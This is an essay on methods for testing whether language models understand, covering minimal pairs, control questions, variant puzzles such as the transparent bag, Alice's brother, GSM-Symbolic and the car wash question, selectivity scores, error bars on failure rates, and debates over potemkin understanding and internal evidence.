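A critic who has found one wrong answer can turn it into an experiment by changing a single fact in the question and asking both versions many times. If this changes the right answer, the two versions form a minimal pair. The fox puzzle gives such a pair, because the farmer needs seven crossings with the small boat and only one with the large boat. A model that proposes the same number of crossings for both boats is not accounting for their size. If that number is one, anyone who asked only about the large boat would think the model had solved the puzzle.

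A control version removes the suspected difficulty and keeps the other demands of the question. For a river-crossing puzzle, it could ask how many items fit in the boat. If the model gets that wrong, it may have failed the original puzzle because it misread the question, so the failure is weak evidence about its planning. Minimal pairs and controls help identify what caused a failure. Fresh variants can also reveal whether a published answer has leaked into the training data.

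### The transparent bag

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs, an ability called theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann say this ability develops between the ages of four and six. In one such task, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the person thinks is inside. The right answer is chocolate, although the child knows that the bag contains popcorn.

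Michal Kosinski gave several language models variations on theory-of-mind tasks and concluded that the models of the time performed about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman altered Kosinski's examples in ways that should not trouble anyone who has a theory of mind, and the models failed. In one alteration, a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" is transparent. The person can see the popcorn, so the right answer about what they believe is in the bag changes from chocolate to popcorn. A model that always repeats the label would pass the original task and fail this one.

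The failure has other possible explanations, because the transparent version requires several inferences. The model has to work out that the person can see into the bag, will therefore recognise the popcorn, and will trust what they see over the label. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the task in small steps to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises its contents. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that this inference is hard for models that have learned about the world only from text.

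If this explanation is right, whether the models failed at theory of mind depends on what theory of mind includes. If knowing about transparent materials is a separate skill, the models may have failed for a reason unrelated to beliefs. But working out what someone else can see is arguably part of tracking their mind. Either way, Pi and colleagues' diagnosis is more useful than the claim that models have no theory of mind, because it predicts that models will do better when the question states that the person recognises the contents.

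Later results were mixed. Keller and Eisenmann describe a large set of tasks from 2024 on which GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language. They also cite work in which models such as GPT-4 passed the original version of a harder task, about what one person thinks another believes, but did not always pass reworded or altered versions. GPT-4 is now an old model, so neither result settles how current models would do.

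### Alice's brother

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) used a simple puzzle template: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? If all the children have the same parents, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different numbers, combined each with three sets of instructions, and gave each model every combination at least 30 times.

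Most of the models were right less than 20 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did best with 65 per cent, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 43. Accuracy differed greatly between versions of the puzzle. GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister. With 60 runs of each version, chance can't explain the difference. Testing only one version, however many times, would have given a misleading result.

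Nezhurina and colleagues describe the four versions as differing only in their numbers, but two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first. This order does not seem to explain the results. In a further test, they added the redundant sentence "Alice is female". GPT-4o was nearly always right on the two versions where Alice had one or two sisters but did much worse on the two where she had four or six, and each pair included both orders. The number of sisters may have mattered, though four versions are too few to be sure.

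They also tried three control questions about the same family: how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are. Most models answered all three correctly nearly every time, including some that had never solved the original puzzle. The question about the girls is the most informative because its answer is also M + 1. Models that got it right could evidently count Alice as a girl and add one. In the original puzzle, they failed to count her among her brother's sisters, and their most common wrong answer was M, which leaves her out. On a version where the models did badly, M was more common than the right answer, so taking the majority answer from many runs would not have helped.

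Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that the models had a severe, general weakness in reasoning. The controls alone support a narrower conclusion, since they show that the models could do most of what the puzzle requires. The evidence for a general weakness comes from other puzzles, such as one about Alice's male and female friends, which produced similarly large differences between versions. The researchers did not conclude that the models could not reason at all, although the paper's title refers to a "complete reasoning breakdown". When the better models answered correctly, their reasoning was usually correct too, but in many runs they did not produce that reasoning.

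The researchers also tested early reasoning models. On a harder puzzle about cousins on both sides of the family, o1-preview was right nearly every time in all six versions, while the smaller o1-mini was almost always wrong. They then designed a puzzle about two circles of colleagues to see whether o1-preview would fail. It was right less than 60 per cent of the time on one version and more than 80 per cent on another in which only one number was different. This was a small adversarial search, but they reported both the puzzle o1-preview solved and the one it struggled with. DeepSeek-R1's results also differed greatly between versions. All of these models have since been replaced.

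Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the cousins puzzle than other ordinary models, answering correctly nearly 40 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers suspected that Claude's developer had trained it on similar puzzles, because it came out after they had published their first ones.

### Fifty versions of each school problem

It is hard to tell from four versions of one puzzle how far a result depends on that puzzle. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, and turned each into a template. They used each template to produce 50 versions with new names and numbers but the same steps to the solution, and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models.

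Scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions, with a gap of more than 12 points between the best and worst sets for Gemma2-9B. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the originals, but by very different amounts. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 fell from 42 per cent to 30.5, while GPT-4o fell from 95 to 94.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some originals had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from that data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

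The score on the originals is uncertain, however, because there were only 100 of them. Phi-3-mini scored 85 per cent on the originals and 80.7 per cent on the new versions. If the 100 questions are a random sample, a score of 85 is compatible with a long-run rate of about 77 to 91 per cent, so the difference could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 new scores. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the comparison should allow for chance in both.

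Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that their results would not be statistically significant on that assumption, but rejected the assumption. They argued that anyone who really understands a problem will solve it whatever names it contains, so a model that solves the original but fails one renamed version does not reason properly. This reply is a defense of a different claim, that models are inconsistent, and doesn't show that their scores fell. It also sets a very high standard. They accepted that people are inconsistent too but expected the effect to be extremely small on problems this easy, and they reported no human baseline.

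Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights. Their statistical method accounted for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may also have had a small drop in performance, which is hard to detect with 100 templates.

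They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When they allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem and argued that the models were very accurate at sums of this size. Gemma2-9B, for example, got 98.9 per cent of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. But small differences add up over several steps. In a problem with four calculations, this difference would lower the score by about two points, compared with an actual drop of about eight. Five of the eight models with a significant change had none under any of four other prompt formats.

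In another experiment, which these objections do not affect, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With such remarks added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent and o1-preview's fell from 92.7 to 77.4, drops too large for sampling error to explain.

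It is less clear how much these drops show about understanding. People usually assume that a maths problem mentions something for a reason, and a few of the remarks could mislead a careful reader. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and the models subtracted the donated items. Testing people on the same problems would show how misleading the remarks are. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, people still commonly refer to the paper, although all 25 models date from 2024 or earlier.

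### Why a right answer can mislead

All of these experiments count a right answer as a success. Li and colleagues questioned this in their study of the car wash question. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it recommends driving whatever the purpose of the trip. To distinguish these, they suggested asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The sensible answer is then to walk, so a model that always recommends driving would get it wrong.

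They first studied seven open-weight models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, for which they could compute the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the final answer instead of estimating them from sampled runs. They asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same question about going for coffee at the same distances, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the models would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

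None of the seven models showed this pattern. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, but it was lower for the car wash than for coffee by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive" for coffee and about 130 times for the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore had a large effect, but not large enough to change the answer. The shortest tested distance at which Qwen3-32B favoured driving to the car wash was 2 kilometres. A screenshot of its answer at 50 metres would suggest that it had ignored the purpose.

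GPT-OSS-120B correctly favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but this is less impressive because it only weakly preferred walking even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away. Changing the destination to a car wash was therefore enough to make it favour driving. The change affected its preference no more than it did in several models that got the question wrong.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the two curves are closely similar, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97 for the car wash. Any two curves that fall with distance will tend to be correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than they sound. The models' preference for walking depended on distance even when the car had to come too, which is more telling. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first, so the experiment does not show how they would have done with it.

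### How typical the car wash question is

Li and colleagues next wrote 500 prompts and ran each of them ten times on 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated condition rules out the tempting answer. The conditions are of five kinds:

- An object has to be present, such as the car at the car wash.
- The chosen means has to be capable of the job. Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot.
- A precondition has to hold. A car with a flat tyre should not be driven.
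- The business has to offer the service. A petrol station may not repair tyres.
- A step or a time limit matters. The shop may be closed.

The models were right 84.2 per cent of the time overall, but only 61.5 per cent on questions where an object had to be present. They averaged between 82 and 93 per cent on each of the other four kinds. The viral question was of the hardest kind, so it is a poor guide to how models handle everyday conditions in general. Models also differed greatly on this kind of question, with Gemini 3.1 Pro right 91 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 61 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 29 per cent.

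Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the tempting detail in 19 scenarios. In one, the car wash was 50 metres away in the strong version, a ten-minute walk away in the medium version and two miles away in the weak version. The share of right answers across the scenarios was 70 per cent for the strong versions, 76 per cent for the medium and 84 per cent for the weak.

They also rewrote the scenarios so that the condition no longer applied. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these, which suggested that some of them were applying conditions where there were none. But the rewrites changed too much else to prove this. In one scenario, washing the car before a road trip became collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. The original and rewritten scenarios differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues checked were similar enough to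 count as minimal pairs.

### One hundred minimal pairs

The last experiment used 100 minimal pairs, which are two versions of a puzzle that differ in a single fact, selected from 141 candidates. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", which reverses the sensible choice because a couch is too heavy to carry. Five trained raters judged each version independently. A pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. The two versions differed in length by a quarter of a word on average. Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two options.

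The measure is called selectivity. In the couch example, let p(A) be how often a model chooses to drive when the condition applies, and p(R) how often it makes the same choice when the condition has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p(A) − p(R)

Selectivity is 0 for a model that always drives (1 − 1) or always walks (0 − 0), and 1 for a model that drives only when it has to (1 − 0). Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice every time the condition applied, but made the same choice 18 per cent of the time when the condition did not apply, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters scored 0.87.

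| | p(A) | p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
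| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Li and colleagues point out that nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but for some of them the difference is too small to be sure of. The 95 per cent intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.74 to 0.89), both DeepSeek models and Gemini 3.1 Pro include the human score. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout were clearly less selective.

All ten models scored higher on the first version of each pair alone than on both versions together, because they all applied a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. GPT-5.4 was right 92 per cent of the time when the condition applied and 69 per cent when it did not, an average of about 80 per cent. With only the first version, its score would have been 92 per cent. The ranking of the models also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 first on p(A) and fourth on selectivity.

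The bias goes the other way for questions like the car wash. In the 16 pairs about an object that has to be present, the models missed the condition 27 per cent of the time and applied it wrongly 19 per cent of the time. They averaged 73 per cent correct on the first versions and 77 per cent across both versions. Most of the misses came from a few models. GPT-5.4 was right in 47 per cent of runs when an object had to be present, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right.

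In a further control, Li and colleagues tested whether models missed the condition because it was unstated. One version of the puzzle added a clause saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry, and another added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's light gray cover. Compared with the irrelevant clause, the relevant one raised Llama 4 Scout's share of right answers by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, but the strongest models had little room to improve. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference, so the gains came from the relevant clause's content.

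### Testing remedies and graders

Anyone who tries to correct a failure can be misled in the same way. Li and colleagues told models to list the necessary conditions before answering. The share of the 500 prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten runs rose from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent. But on the prompts where a hidden condition applied, the share fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent, so the overall gain came entirely from the other prompts.

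Three such instructions were tested on four models with the minimal pairs, and only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, of four points for DeepSeek R1. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With it, DeepSeek R1 was still right nearly every time the condition applied, but it wrongly applied absent conditions about 31 points more often. Its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53, a decline that testing only the original puzzles would not have revealed.

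Using a model to mark the answers can introduce a similar error. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 marking instructions that mentioned the condition from the first version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version as wrong. With instructions that contained only the question, the correct answer and the response to be marked, it made no mistakes on the same answers.

### Limits of the pairs

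Li and colleagues measured only which option a model chose. A high selectivity score therefore shows that the answers depend on the right fact, at least in these scenarios, but not how the model arrived at them. The models had to pick one of two options, whereas in ordinary use they can ask a question or give qualified advice. The study used model versions available in July 2026 and prompts in English.

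The 22 raters also helped select the pairs, which inflates the human score, and some of them saw revised versions of scenarios they had judged in an earlier round. Claude helped draft the scenarios, and two of the ten models are from the Claude family, though neither scored highest.

The viral question may also have entered the training data, which could have raised scores on the versions where the condition applies. Pairing partly corrects for this, because a model that had only learned to answer "drive" to questions about car washes would also answer "drive" when the errand is buying a gift card there, and its selectivity on that pair would be zero.

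## Whether failure rates should replace single examples

A screenshot of one wrong answer does not show how many right answers the same model gave. A failure rate does, because it counts every attempt. It is the share of wrong answers that a named model version gives over a stated set of questions and number of runs. Other people can put the same questions to a later model, or to human volunteers, and compare the results. Hofstadter's nine exchanges with GPT-3 do not allow this comparison because they were selected from an unknown number.

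### Error bars

A rate can also come with a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, so the test score estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. If a model fails a share p of n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. For a model that fails 50 of 1,000 questions, the interval runs from about 3.6 to 6.4 per cent. For one that fails 5 of 100, it runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 per cent, though the formula is rough with so few failures.

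Part of the uncertainty in a measured failure rate comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and part from the randomness of the model's answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from those the model never gets right to those it always gets right. Two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Including many different questions is therefore more important than running each one many times.

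Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness from a model's answers. A true-or-false question that the model gets right in 60 per cent of runs becomes one it always gets right, and one it gets right in 40 per cent becomes one it always gets wrong. This can make the differences between questions larger, and it changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

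Detecting small differences between models takes many questions. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points, even when both models answer the same questions. With 198 questions and one run each, the difference must be about 13 percentage points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it. The retests of Marcus's prompts used between 6 and 80 questions, so they could reveal only large changes.

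### Which questions to count

Miller's formulas don't account for how the pool of questions was chosen, which can affect the failure rate more than sampling error does. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed 2 to 4 per cent of its easy prompts, while the best model that Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7, failed 45 per cent of their impossible tasks. Neither figure measures how often people get bad answers when they use chatbots for their own purposes.

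For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 college students to use ChatGPT as they normally would for two weeks and to report some of their conversations through a browser extension. The students described what they wanted from each conversation and how it went, rated it from 1 to 5, and attached a link to it. Two researchers then read the reports and conversations, and counted a failure only if the student's comment or rating indicated that the conversation had not met its goal. Of the 206 reports, 194 were usable, and 45 of those (23 per cent) described failures.

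| Type of request | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and explanation | 78 | 21 | 27% |
| Writing and editing | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| Planning and advice | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Coding | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| Mathematics | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Brainstorming | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Summarising | 6 | 2 | 33% |

(The table leaves out four conversations of other types, which had no failures. Ojewale and colleagues print 11.8 per cent for mathematics, but two failures in 16 conversations make 12.5.)

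Conversations about coding seem to fail more often than those about mathematics, but the samples are too small to be sure. The coding sample had eight failures in 25, which is compatible with a long-run rate between about 15 and 54 per cent. The mathematics sample had two in 16, which is compatible with a rate between about 2 and 38 per cent. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the same students contributed several conversations each.

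The students also chose which conversations to report. Ojewale and colleagues had asked for ones worth reflecting on, good or bad, so the 23 per cent could be higher or lower than the rate for all conversations. They suggest having the software collect a random sample as well, but this would not reveal mistakes that the students failed to notice. The researchers found only seven failures that were mainly factual errors, and regard this as a minimum.

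Few of the failures resembled the absurd answers that critics publish. In 15 of them, ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student had in mind, and in another 10 it never produced anything usable despite repeated attempts. One student was dissatisfied because a piece of writing "still sounded very AI", which is hardly evidence that ChatGPT did not understand the request. The failure rate in ordinary use is the right one for deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, but researchers testing a claim about understanding may learn more from puzzles designed to separate understanding from other ways of getting the answer.

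### Many answers from a few problems

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent, and in many tests they are not. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of the questions about it wrong, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. When Miller allowed for this in the DROP results of Anthropic's models, the standard error was about three times as large. For a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, it was nearly twice as large.

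*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) is an extreme case of drawing many answers from few problems, and it reports this openly. It analysed 2,316 answers from 12 models in 11 languages, but these came from 22 questions with only eight underlying structures. Each model gave up to 198 answers, 72 of them to versions of a single problem about a bank of fog. If a model got half of 198 independent questions right, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. If it instead solved either all versions of a structure or none, its answers would amount to at most eight independent results, and the margin would be at least 35 points.

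A single faulty problem can also distort a failure rate. In one of Beesetty's problems, all the puppies of Ibrahim's dogs have spots, and the solver has to work out what percentage of all the puppies in the problem are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots on Ibrahim's puppies. The official answer was still 89 per cent, but the translated text supported 11 per cent, which is what the Bengali answers typically gave. All 46 answers to these versions were therefore marked wrong. Beesetty found the fault by reading individual questions after the human reviewers' results looked odd. Single examples are therefore useful even to people who prefer rates, because a percentage doesn't show whether the marking was right.

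### Two models that each fail 5 per cent

An average failure rate also hides whether a model fails at random or always on the same kind of question. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions about family relationships and each gets about 50 wrong. Model A has a 5 per cent chance of failing any given question in any run. Model B always fails the 50 questions that require counting a girl among her brother's sisters, and never fails the other 950.

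| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the 1,000 questions | About 50 | 50 |
| Wrong again when someone repeats the 50 failed questions | 2 or 3 | 50 |
| Wrong out of 1,000 if each question gets the majority answer from three runs | About 7 | 50 |
| Failure rate on a set where half the questions are about a brother's sisters | 5% | 50% |

Model A can evidently answer every kind of question in the set, so its mistakes look like lapses in performance. A critic who published one of these mistakes would show that the model is unreliable, which matters if a single mistake could do harm, but would give little reason to doubt that it understands family relationships.

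Model B's failures are more revealing, because the model lacks, or cannot use, something that all 50 questions require. If it can say how many girls are in the family but fails to count Alice as her brother's sister, however the question is worded, then it does not fully understand the word "sister". If instead all 50 questions share an unusual phrase, and the model answers correctly when that phrase is replaced, then the phrase is the problem. Minimal pairs and control questions can distinguish these explanations, unlike the 5 per cent figure. Neither explanation would show that Model B fails to understand "cousin" or "grandmother".

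Critics who prefer examples have a good point. Repeating a puzzle that Model B failed, then trying some variants, would show more about its understanding of "sister" than its score on the whole test. But a single screenshot of a failure looks the same whether it comes from Model A or Model B.

### Sorting failures into kinds

To find such a pattern in a real model, someone has to decide which failures are of the same kind. Beesetty's study began as an attempt to measure one kind, "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. A second category, "reasoning drift", covers answers that begin correctly but contain a later mistake that spreads through the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 read every answer and looked for evidence of each category.

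Half of the 1,546 failures had evidence of more than one category, nearly always the same two. Beesetty's software labelled each failure with the first category that fitted, so the result depended on the order in which it checked the categories. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 per cent.

Native speakers of the 11 languages then reviewed a sample of the answers. They agreed with Claude 98 per cent of the time on whether an answer was right, but only 51 per cent of the time on whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse, when chance alone would have produced 46 per cent. The category was still usable, because a second group of native speakers agreed with the first in 83.5 per cent of the cases that both found clear. Most of the disagreement with Claude came from its original instructions, since it agreed with the second group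 in 82 per cent of clear cases when Beesetty gave it the same instructions as the people.

These results favour counting wrong answers over classifying them, because people and models agreed far more on which answers were wrong than on what kind of failure each one was. But the results also show that people can classify failures fairly consistently when they have a clear definition and an example. A critic who claims that a model's failures are all of one kind should therefore show that other people classify them the same way without knowing the critic's verdict.

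### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were supposedly only façades. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that they did not.

Their argument depends on what they call a keystone, a small set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. An interpretation f of a concept marks each possible use of it as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions is a keystone if every human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with f* everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere. This formalizes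 their point that an exam that works for people may not work for models.

Mancoridis and colleagues took a correct definition of a concept as their starting point. They then gave the models three tasks: judging whether something is an example of the concept, producing an example that meets certain conditions, and editing a text so that it becomes an example or stops being one. After defining a concept correctly, the models failed both the production and the editing tasks 40 per cent of the time. The published failure rate for judging examples is 55 per cent, but this is double the actual error rate of about 27.5 per cent, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 100.

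They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and, in a separate session, to judge what they had produced. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, in fewer than 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but failed more of the editing tasks. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures do not describe current ones.

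A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a correct definition does not establish understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection with a further analysis that counted a concept only if the model had also judged several examples correctly. The model's results on other examples were only modestly better under this stricter test. But they did not report how people performed on the same tasks, and relied on examples of mistakes that they thought people who understand the concept would not make.

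The post's writer also complains that doubling the rates makes them look worse. Only the rate for judging examples had been doubled, but the post halves all three and so gives 20 per cent for production and editing instead of 40. Even with these lower figures, the writer accepts that the results are some evidence that models generalise poorly, and doubts that people would fail as often.

The formal definition is also too strict to support a conclusion about understanding. A model that misapplied a concept once in a thousand uses would disagree with f* somewhere and so would have potemkin understanding. The definition also assumes that models always give the same answer to the same question, which they often don't. The evidence is therefore in how often the models fail. Their failure on 40 per cent of production tasks is a good reason not to infer that a model can use a concept because it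 can define it. But a model that knew nothing about the concepts would have misjudged about half of the examples, and these models misjudged little more than a quarter. The results fit partial and uneven understanding better than no understanding.

### Three positions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham hold that rates decide whether a system understands, and they set limits on average scores and ridiculous answers. Model B fails every question about a brother's sisters, so they could deal with it by choosing a narrower subject, but someone would first have to notice the pattern. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist quoted by Stanford HAI, wants researchers to infer underlying abilities from patterns across many tests, as psychologists do with people. That would keep more information than a single average, but researchers would still have to agree on what they are measuring. Participants at the workshop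 where he spoke hardly agreed on what "reasoning" means.

The case for relying on failure rates would be much weaker if a model's rate on one broad, well-designed set of questions did not predict its rate on another set about the same subject. This has already happened with very narrow sets. GPT-4's failure rate on one version of the puzzle about Alice's brother predicted its rate on another version very poorly.

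In his argument from robustness, Marcus gives more weight to systematic failures, even rare ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues do the same when they object to models that fail a problem after the names in it are changed. Similarly, Mancoridis and colleagues see evidence of a missing concept in a pattern of answers that no person would give.

People who plainly understand something can still make systematic mistakes about it. For example, they reliably see a hollow mask as a face that bulges outward, even when they know it is hollow. A systematic failure is therefore not decisive evidence by itself that a language model does not understand. It becomes strong evidence when control questions rule out other explanations and people who have the concept almost never make the same mistake.

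Others think that behaviour alone cannot settle the question. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that two systems can give similar answers through different internal computations, so similar behaviour can make them seem more alike than they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey mainly about safety, describes behavioural research as the study of inputs and outputs on a finite set of tests, and mechanistic research as the study of the computations that connect them. The main difficulty for behavioural tests is that they are finite. A program that has stored the answers to 1,000 sums will give the same answers to those sums as a program that can add. A new sum would expose the difference, so behaviour can sometimes settle the matter, but no one can try every question.

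Beckmann and Queloz argue that discoveries about the inside of models make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate patterns of language. They say these discoveries must be combined with a theory of what understanding is, because a pattern of activity inside a model is not labelled as a concept. They also find that models combine mechanisms differently from human thought, so someone judging by internal evidence might conclude that a model understands something in a different way from people.

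Researchers can test a claim about a model's internals by disabling or changing the part in question. If they disabled the part that supposedly represents sibling relationships in Model B and the model's answers stayed the same, that part would not explain the model's 950 successes. This result would refute one explanation, but not the view that internal evidence is necessary. That view would be weakened if careful behavioural tests, such as measurements of selectivity, predicted a model's mistakes on new questions so well that knowing its internals did not improve the predictions. Researchers could check this on open-weight models by having two teams predict the same model's failures before it is tested, one using only questions and answers and the other also examining the model's internals.
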